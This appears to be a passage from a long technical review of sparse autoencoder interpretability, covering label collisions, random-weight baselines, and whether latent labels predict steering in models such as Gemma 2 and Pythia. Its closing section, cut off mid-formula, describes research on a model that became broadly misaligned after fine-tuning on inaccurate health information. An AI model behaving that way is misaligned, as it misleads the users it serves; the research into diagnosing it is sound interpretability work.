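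Real latents with the same label usually differ in where they fire, and a detection test can then penalise the label slightly. Suppose that one latent fires on the language of contracts and another on criminal law, and that both have the label "legal terms". Suppose also that the judge applies every label perfectly, and that 2% of the random non-activating passages contain legal terms of some other kind. The contract latent would get these balanced accuracies:

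| Label for the contract latent | Tested against random passages | Tested against passages that activate the criminal-law latent |
|---|---|---|
| "legal terms" | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| "contract terms" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two labels' scores differ by 0.01 on the usual test (middle column), which is less than the sampling error of a typical score. They differ by 0.50 on the test in the last column.

McCann's discrimination score works like the last column. It tests whether a label distinguishes its latent from that latent's nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Ma and colleagues use close counterexamples for a similar purpose, but those sentences need not activate any particular neighbour. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer, because its harder passages do activate a similar latent. It runs this test on 100 random latents in each SAE and on the 100 whose removal damages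 the model most.

More specific labels are sometimes possible. For the latent that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions, the model trained in *SAEExplainer* produced a label that named the programming language Dart and objects such as its Flutter package. Text written from the new label strongly activated the latent. The new label would probably also score better on a discrimination test if the neighbouring latents respond to other programming languages.

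### Which neighbours count

The result of a discrimination test depends on which latents count as neighbours. Neighbours could be latents that fire on the same tokens or latents with similar decoder directions. McCann expects the ranking of labels to stay fairly stable across different choices but has not checked this.

A pair of latents in a Pythia 160M SAE gives some reason for doubt. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that one fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). But the first fired 316 times in the sample, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Their overlap, the number of shared firings divided by the number of tokens on which at least one fired, is

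7 / (316 + 57 − 7) ≈ 0.019

Choosing a test's neighbours by overlap would almost certainly exclude this pair, while choosing them by decoder direction would include it. Accurate labels would then pass easily, because "the" and "whose" are easy to tell apart.

However, the two latents have nearly the same effect on the model's output. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, both raised the score of the word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). Across the test prompts, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Distinct, accurate labels can therefore hide that two latents have nearly the same effect, which is the opposite of a collision. Such labels would still score well on a discrimination test based on activating text.

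Other near-duplicates may differ too little for the explainer model to distinguish them. If two latents fire on almost the same text and have almost the same direction, they share a label because the dictionary contains duplicates. A more careful label would not help here, though it would in the legal example.

### Would machine labels collide as often?

People wrote the 722 labels, whereas language models wrote most of the labels on Neuronpedia. McCann argues that machine labels should collide at least as often, because explainer models are given fewer examples and their labels are judged by scores that don't penalise collision. This is plausible but untested. The people also had a reason to reuse labels, because Marks and colleagues wanted to summarise circuits with dozens or hundreds of nodes, which are easier to read when latents with the same role share a name. They acknowledge that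 labels may vary with the annotator and the task.

Machine labels also vary more in wording, so a count of identical labels would overstate their variety. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labeled a latent in layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B "the plural form of nouns", one in layer 5 "variations and plural forms of nouns", and a latent of Pythia 70M "references to plural forms of nouns". By McCann's measure these are three unique labels, although they mean practically the same thing.

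McCann also proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents with exactly the same label, but this has the same weakness. The score of a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.90 to 0.90/101, or about 0.009. An explainer model could avoid nearly all of this penalty by rewording the label for each latent, without making the labels more informative. The adjustment also lowers a good label's score whenever someone gives the same label to another latent, even one in a different model.

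Pooling the two models and their layers raises the count as well. If the four "plural nouns" latents in the eight-latent example are in different layers, the label and layer together identify all eight latents, and a latent's address on Neuronpedia always includes the layer. A model may also represent the same thing at several layers, and then the repeated label is correct each time.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports this second point. It trains a model to describe latents when told which layer they came from. The descriptions changed little without the correct layer, with 77% of their tokens staying the same when the layer was left out and 75% when it was wrong. A simpler method in the paper, which gives a latent the description of its nearest neighbour, worked better when it could search all layers than when it could search only the latent's own.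 Both results suggest that similar latents occur at many layers, so a latent's description is little help in identifying its layer.

Pooling can't explain all of the collision, though. Marks and colleagues used three SAEs for each layer of Gemma and 19 in total for Pythia, so eighteen layers of Gemma and all of Pythia contain at most 54 + 19 = 73 dictionaries. At least 29 of the 101 "plural nouns" latents must therefore share a dictionary with another latent of the same label, and the true number could be much higher.

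No one seems to have published a count of repeated labels within a single Neuronpedia dictionary. McCann calls such a count an obvious next step. Counting identical labels would be easy for Gemma Scope, because its labels are available as structured files that list each latent's number and description (*Exploring the coherence of features explanations in the GemmaScope*). Finding differently worded labels that mean the same thing would be harder. The result would apply only to the dictionary counted, since another SAE trained on the same data can have different latents.

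Indirect evidence suggests that a count would find many shared labels. Zhang and Wang found that latents with more similar decoder directions tend to have more similar labels (a rank correlation of 0.42). They examined over 600 SAEs and treated two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Visitors who run a passage through a model are especially likely to see these latents.

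The sample may also make label collisions look rarer than they are, because its 722 latents are a tiny part of their dictionaries. Identifying one latent in a full dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits of information, which the labels can provide only if every one is unique. As people or models label more of a dictionary, a label that was unique among a few hundred latents may turn out to fit many others.

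### When a shared label is enough

A shared label does the most harm in claims about mechanism. If a researcher reports that a model "uses a plural nouns latent" to choose a verb, the description fits 101 latents in this collection, some of which may play no part in that choice. McCann suggests reading such a claim as about one unspecified member of the group. Giving the latent's address shows which one is meant, but the reader still has to look at its examples and effects to learn how it differs from the others.

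For other purposes, it is enough to know which group a latent belongs to. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They then examined the 67 latents in the classifier's Pythia circuit on Neuronpedia, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, this raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Switching off the same number of random latents had almost no effect. Marks and colleagues had to recognise which latents concerned gender, but they didn't need to tell one gender latent from another.

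## Labels for networks with random weights

The tests described so far used trained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, labelled latents in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about language and can't predict text. In many of their tests, these labels scored about as well as those for a trained model, so an accurate label isn't necessarily a sign of what a model has learned.

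### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control. The random versions differ in what happens to the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. In the control, the model keeps its trained weights, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector.

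They trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied, on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, with 32 latents active on each token. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 random latents per SAE and then score the labels by fuzzing, reported as AUROC. In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results.

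The main results appear as curves, but Heap and colleagues also list scores for two random latents from each of eight layers of Pythia 6.9B. These are the averages for each version's 16 latents:

| Version | What is random | Average fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | 0.85 |
| Randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores | 0.87 |
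| Fully randomised | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before Pythia's training began | 0.84 |
| Control | The input vectors, drawn anew for every token | 0.49 |

The first four averages are too close to tell apart with 16 latents each. The control shows that the procedure doesn't give every SAE a good score. The control's activations contain no consistent information about the text, so the explainer model could only produce vague labels about function words and punctuation, which didn't help the judge.

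Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in Pythia 70M, but it narrowed with model size. They suspect that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to label. The dictionary sizes fit this explanation. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The dictionaries for Pythia 70M have about 33,000 latents, too few for one per token, while those for Pythia 6.9B have about 262,000.

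Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it. For Pythia 1B, they also trained very small dictionaries, with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active per token. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their labels scored about the same.

### A latent for "vegetables"

Latent 10,092 in layer 24 of the fully randomised Pythia 6.9B fires on the word "vegetables", and its label scored 0.960, even though the network has never learned what vegetables are.

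1. The random embeddings give "vegetables" an arbitrary vector, but the vector is the same every time the word appears.
2. In a space with n dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n in size. Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Hardly any other token will have a similar vector.
3. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The random weights also stay fixed, so the word still leaves a recognisable trace many layers later.
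4. The SAE has latents to spare, and giving one to this trace reduces its reconstruction error.
5. The explainer model sees "vegetables" marked in every passage and names the word. The judge then has an easy task.

The fourth step needs only a simple encoder. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the latent's encoder weights equal the vector for "vegetables", and its offset is −0.5. On "vegetables", the latent's activation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On a typical other token, the sum is at most about 0.016 − 0.5, which is negative, so the activation is zero.

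Heap and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Suppose that an input vector x combines a few active items from a long list, such as the words or subjects present in a text:

x = Dz + ε

Here z says which items are active and how strongly, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed, but z is the same and still has only a few active items, so an SAE may be able to find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments, random networks with these steps seemed to preserve the sparse structure and sometimes increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. The control suggests that added sparsity alone would not be enough, because a label can only describe a latent whose activity depends on the text.

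Language suits this process because individual words are rare and already carry meaning. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where an earlier study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to a simple pattern in the input.

The full label for latent 10,092 adds that "vegetables" is often associated with food, health and nutrition. This is true of the passages, but the random network doesn't encode the association. Its vector for "vegetables" is no closer to the one for "carrots" than to the one for "carburettor". The explainer model took the association from the passages and its own knowledge of English.

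Even a perfect label score would show only that the description fits the text on which the latent fires, not that the network learned a concept or uses one. In this case, the latent does carry information about which word the network has just received.

Some labels with high scores did not describe the text well. A latent in layer 16 of the same random network has a label about polite expressions of gratitude, which scored 0.946. The five passages printed with it have nothing to do with gratitude, but all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". In the version that kept its embeddings, a label about the token "ol" scored 0.926, although the printed passages contain "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". The explainer model may have received other passages that fitted the labels better. Another possible explanation is that Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, and Chen found that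 the marks in a fuzzing test can reveal the answer.

### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
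- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires.

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 random latents from each SAE, using up to 15 top-activating passages per latent. A second copy ran a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random passages. In one common SAE design, labels were right 90% of the time on average for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen decoder. Some baseline latents had quite abstract labels, such as one about words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

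The label scores come from a single run, but van der Ben and colleagues found that averages over many latents are fairly steady, so a large difference would probably have been visible. The close result is less surprising than the word "random" suggests, because labels reflect the encoder, which could learn freely in both decoder baselines.

The soft-frozen decoder could also learn a good deal. If d₀ is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, then

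d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

still satisfies the constraint. The latent could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction of a real concept, when random directions in this model typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out a close match but leaves room for a useful partial one.

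The frozen encoder is a better test of labels because it fixes nearly everything that determines when a latent fires. Only about 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7, so label scores can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. That is still a large share for latents with random encoder weights. Gemma itself was trained, so related words probably have similar activation vectors, and a random direction with a high threshold will sometimes pick out a group of related words.

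Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines also match trained SAEs on three other tests:

| Test | Best baseline | Trained SAE | Runs in which the trained SAE was significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations (share of variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 30 of 30 comparisons |
| Predicting a known concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 | 21 of 30 comparisons |
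| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 | 20 of 30 comparisons |

The last column covers two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three runs of each SAE. Across these, the trained SAEs were usually better than the baselines, though often only slightly, so "match" is too strong. The best baseline was the frozen decoder for the 0.69 figure and the soft-frozen decoder for the other two.

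An experiment on artificial data shows that an SAE can do well on such tests and still miss most of the directions in its data. Korznikov and colleagues built activation vectors that each combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

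### What separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues expected latents in trained models to be more abstract, and looked for a simple way to measure this. They took each latent's top-activating examples and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

The "vegetables" latent has an entropy of 0 because all its activation falls on one token. The published values appear to be rescaled, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. The next table uses the listed latents from the three earliest and three latest layers, so each average covers only six latents.

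| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 20–28 | Fuzzing, layers 0–8 | Fuzzing, layers 20–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Fully randomised | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

In early layers, the latents of both the trained and the random network respond to one or two tokens. In later layers, the trained network's latents respond to many more, while the random network's still respond to one or two. The random network's labels even score better in these later layers, presumably because labels for single words score well, as they did in the audit by Parkhamchuk and Payne. Ranking dictionaries by average label score could therefore favour those that have learned least.

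The control's latents had an average entropy of 0.54 without following any pattern in the text, so high entropy alone doesn't show learning. Unlike the control, the trained model has some latents that combine high entropy with a good label. One in layer 20 fires on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90, a combination that no single token could explain.

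The measure can also underrate how abstract a latent is. A latent that fires only on "the", and only in legal documents, would have an entropy of 0, even though the model must use the surrounding words to recognise the context. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't claim that entropy measures abstractness directly.

Later work supports their main finding with another model and a score that involves no marked tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs for a trained and a random GPT-2 and found that detection scores could be high for the random one too. The paper proposes telling the two apart by retraining the SAE from a different random start, because the random model's latents did not reappear when the researchers did this. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* cites both Heap and Korznikov as critics of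 label scores but doesn't repeat their experiments.

Related evidence comes from image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several interpretability measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one measure, CKNNA. This shows that other interpretability scores need a random baseline too, though the paper didn't test written labels.

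The entropy result has less support, since it comes from one family of models and from the paper that proposed the measure. Both groups recommend that researchers routinely run random baselines, which take a moderate amount of computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, and Heap and colleagues about 70 hours for each version of Pythia 6.9B. A researcher who wants to present a label as evidence of learning could check whether any latent in a randomised copy of the same model gets an equivalent label, a test that the label "vegetables" would fail.

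## Choosing latents to steer by their labels

Heap and colleagues got accurate labels for latents from networks that had learned nothing about language. Readers can still use such a label to predict when a latent fires, but steering depends on how the latent affects the model's output. A researcher searches the labels for a subject, finds a latent whose label matches, and expects steering with it to make the model write about that subject. Yet the label is usually based only on text on which the latent fired.

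### Swapping neuron values in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues ran an early causal test of automatic labels in 2023. They checked GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons against both when the neurons fire and what happens when their values are changed.

To check when a neuron fires, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted its label and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label. For the 300 labels they tested, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of

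2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) ≈ 0.56

Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained information. But among the GPT-4 labels tested, all of which had high simulation scores, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

To check for effects, they swapped values between two runs of the model:

1. Choose a prompt whose answer depends on the concept in the label, and which the model always completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is".
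2. Run the model on the same prompt with a different country, and record the values of the neurons whose labels mention locations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give those neurons the recorded values.
4. Count a success if the model now names the other country's capital.

Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers and changing the tense of verbs. Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons ranging from the best-matching 1% of a layer to the whole layer. For comparison, they also swapped random groups of the same size, and groups whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test prompts.

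On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, so some neurons did carry the concepts, but choosing by label missed them. Single neurons were also poor units to intervene on, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping just one changed the answer.

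### AxBench and its simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran a much larger test with SAE latents. They drew 500 of Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope SAEs at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of the labels. For each label, they steered the chat version of the model with the latent that carried it, to test whether the model would work the labelled concept into its answers.

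Matching latents to concepts this way tests the label and the latent together. If a label is wrong, a prompt can still make the model write about what the label describes, but steering with the latent can't. Every competing method also started from the label's words, either directly or through example texts that GPT-4o mini wrote to fit them.

To steer with a latent, Wu and colleagues added its decoder direction d to the activation vector:

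h′ = h + α · m · d

Here m is the latent's maximum activation according to Neuronpedia, and α is an adjustable factor. They tried 14 factors per concept on ten general instructions, chose the best factor on five of these and scored the other five. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean,

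S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give an example from their own use of this score. They turned up a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. With 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, the answer scored 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

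These are the averages over the four layers in AxBench:

| Method | What steers the model | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | A small set of extra weights, trained on example answers | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained on examples with and without the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
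| SAE, by label | The latent that carries the label | 0.165 |
| SAE, by activation | The latent that best separates examples with and without the concept | 0.157 |

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues measured how well each method detects a concept in text. The latent chosen by its label had an average AUROC of 0.695, and the one chosen by activation had 0.917. A dictionary therefore often contained a better detector than the one chosen by label, but steering with it worked no better, as the last row shows.

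Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen think AxBench underrated SAEs. They labeled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, instead of using an explainer model. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share passed a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 that allows fair comparison between rare and common tags. They then dropped tags that had too few posts, dropped latents that had little measured effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

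On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. The method failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

Jørgensen and Hansen also question the choice of SAEs. Wu and colleagues used SAEs that Neuronpedia had already labelled, which have more latents active on each token than the sparsest Gemma Scope SAEs. Earlier work suggested that sparser SAEs might steer better, but Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference when they compared the two kinds. They also state that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so a single shared strength is unlikely to explain the gap either.

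The new labels explain some of the improvement, but they also made the task easier. Prompting improved along with steering, probably because an answer can include "baseball" more naturally than a description of some pattern of tokens. The 50 pairs were also the best cases from a dictionary of 131,000 latents, whereas AxBench drew its labels without such a selection. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the latents their method had selected with their original Neuronpedia labels. These latents still steered better than random ones with Neuronpedia labels, so the selection helped even without new labels.

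The judge model adds some noise to the scores. With a latent for ornithology turned up, the steered model wrote a biography of Walt Disney in which he was a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this text a 0 on whether it included the concept.

### Latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a simpler explanation for the failures, which is that many latents have hardly any effect of the labelled kind. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and check whether the model actually favours one of these tokens. The output score is the increase in

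P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Since V is about 256,000 for Gemma 2, P is almost equal to p for any token near the top. The test takes only one run of the model per latent.

A latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and its decoder direction also points to "primary", but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough to have any effect, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if each word followed "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and promotes "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue a story with a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". None of the tokens that activate this latent most strongly are among those it promotes, so an explainer model given only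 the marked tokens would have little reason to mention hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents mostly matched the tokens that activated them and had output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and latents in the layers between tended to score low on both measures. About 60% of all latents had an output score below 0.01. Searching by label without considering output scores will therefore often return latents that steer poorly, even if their labels are accurate.

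### How much of the gap came from the labels?

Difference in means takes its direction from texts written to fit the label, so a mislabelled latent can't explain its score of only 0.239. ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction and scored 0.543, so reasonably good directions exist for many of these concepts. No other method in AxBench that adds a single direction came closer to prompting, which scored 0.894, so the latents' labels are unlikely to explain the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. They could account for at most the 0.378 points between the SAE latents and ReFT-r1.

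Arad and colleagues reran part of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B. They kept the same labels and compared steering with all latents to steering with only those whose output score was at least 0.1.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
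| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The rerun without a filter raised the scores by 0.10 and 0.25, although it used the same labels. The most likely cause is that the two groups apply a latent differently. Arad and colleagues describe basing the steering strength on the strongest activation in the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues used the latent's own maximum activation.

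The filter added another 0.25 at layer 20 and 0.08 at layer 31. But it raises the average partly by leaving out concepts, because each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent and is dropped along with it. The higher average doesn't help a researcher who needs one of the missing concepts. The improvement at layer 20 is also uneven, since a threshold of 0.01 gave a lower score (0.338) than a threshold of 0.001 (0.373).

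So the steering procedure and the choice of latents explain much of the gap between SAEs and ReFT-r1, and changing them doesn't require rewriting any labels. Wrong labels may explain a good part of the rest. The output score compares a latent's effect with the tokens it promotes, not with its label, so a latent with a strong effect and the wrong label passes the filter and then fails the benchmark. Measuring directly how much of the gap wrong labels explain would require relabeling the AxBench latents and changing nothing else, which no one seems to have done.

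### Adding the output to the evidence

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) changed what the explainer model is given. They aimed to describe latents that are easier to understand from what they promote than from what activates them, like the seven output-centric ones in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit. They compared the usual activating passages with two kinds of evidence about the output.

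VocabProj takes less compute and needs only the model's weights. It gives the explainer model the 50 tokens with the highest output weights, much like those on Neuronpedia's pages, and the 50 with the lowest. For the unit labelled "reliable" on Neuronpedia, the second list would have included the related words that the unit suppresses. TokenChange holds the latent at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, then gives the explainer model the tokens whose scores changed most on average. This takes more compute but measures an actual effect, including anything that later layers do with the latent.

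Some latents only make sense when you look at both the text that activates them and the words they promote. For example, one latent fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that the latent is for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels against both the latent's input and its output. For the input, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. A label passed if the first five produced the higher average activation, which is a lenient standard. For the output, they generated text with the latent turned up, then did the same with two random latents. A judge saw the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that the label described, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

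For Gemma 2 2B, the labels based on activating passages were Neuronpedia's own, so this is a direct test of what a visitor would use for steering. In the SAEs trained on the model's main activation vectors, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of these labels, compared with 56% for labels from VocabProj and 55% for labels from TokenChange. Suppose the judge is always right when a label describes the effect, and guesses otherwise. If x is the share of labels that describe the effect, then

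x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.49

and x is about 0.24. By the same calculation, 56% corresponds to about a third of the labels. Evidence about the output helps, but most latents still have no label that identifies their effect.

Labels based on activating passages did better on the input test. Giving the explainer model both kinds of evidence worked best overall, and for Gemma 2 it improved both results by 6% to 10% over the best single method. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model merge the separate labels into one summary, it did worse than the other ways of combining them. A site that wants to show both kinds of evidence might therefore do better to display two separate labels than a merged one.

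The output can also help to label latents that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions of the output to find text that activated some Gemma 2 SAE latents that had seemed dead.

### Ninety SAEs compared

If label scores predicted how well steering works, researchers could at least use them to choose an SAE. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether they do with 90 SAEs. They trained 30 for each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they had a language model label 1,000 latents and predict from the labels which passages would activate them. They then steered with 100 of these latents and scored the results as in AxBench.

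The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' label scores and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that the SAE with the better labels also steers better in about 65% of pairs, or (1 + τ)/2, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among those with hundreds of active latents per token, but each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

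The study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the best-labeled latents within an SAE are also the best for steering. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, which is more relevant to that question and even less encouraging.

Wang and colleagues also propose their own way of choosing latents. They turn a latent up and measure how much the probability of the most likely next token changes:

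ΔC = log p(before) − log p(after)

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, ΔC is −0.92. They looked for latents with large changes in either direction and compared the results with those from selecting by output score.

| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
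| Selection by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

In Wang and colleagues' table, their method beats the output score by 13% to 41%. The 52.52% advantage they report is the difference between the two methods' average gains over no selection, about 128% for theirs and 75% for the output score. They tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so the scores after selection are somewhat optimistic.

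Among the selected latents, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. ΔC does not measure a latent's meaning. A latent that makes the model certain to write "the" would score well on it, so a researcher still has to find out what the chosen latents do.

### Starting from the effect

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* describes each latent's effects from the weights alone, without text or an explainer model. It lists the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes, then tests whether the top ten are similar in spelling, whether they are similar in meaning, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass all three tests. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which the paper sets at the median values for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

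The paper then checks the predictions by switching latents off. It pairs each latent that passed with one that did not, active at the same position and of similar size. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the latent that passed had the larger effect on the score of its top token. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for latents that passed, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. A coherent token list is therefore good evidence of a latent's effect. For the remaining three-quarters of latents, no short list of words describes the effect. Some of them may influence which earlier words the next layer attends to.

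How well this method works also depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers promote a coherent group of tokens, while over half do in the final layer. Someone who steers Llama with an early latent can't tell its effect from a list of the tokens it promotes.

Choosing one latent at a time may itself limit steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activations best track a behaviour does not give the best possible steering. One reason is that a dictionary can split a concept between several latents. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe (a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour) steered about equally well, so a method that picks only the top scorers can miss useful ones.

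Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from a behaviour and look for the latents that caused it. They worked at OpenAI with a model that had been through extra training on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more generally. From the same prompts, they collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one not. They then estimated how much each latent had contributed to an answer by

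δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

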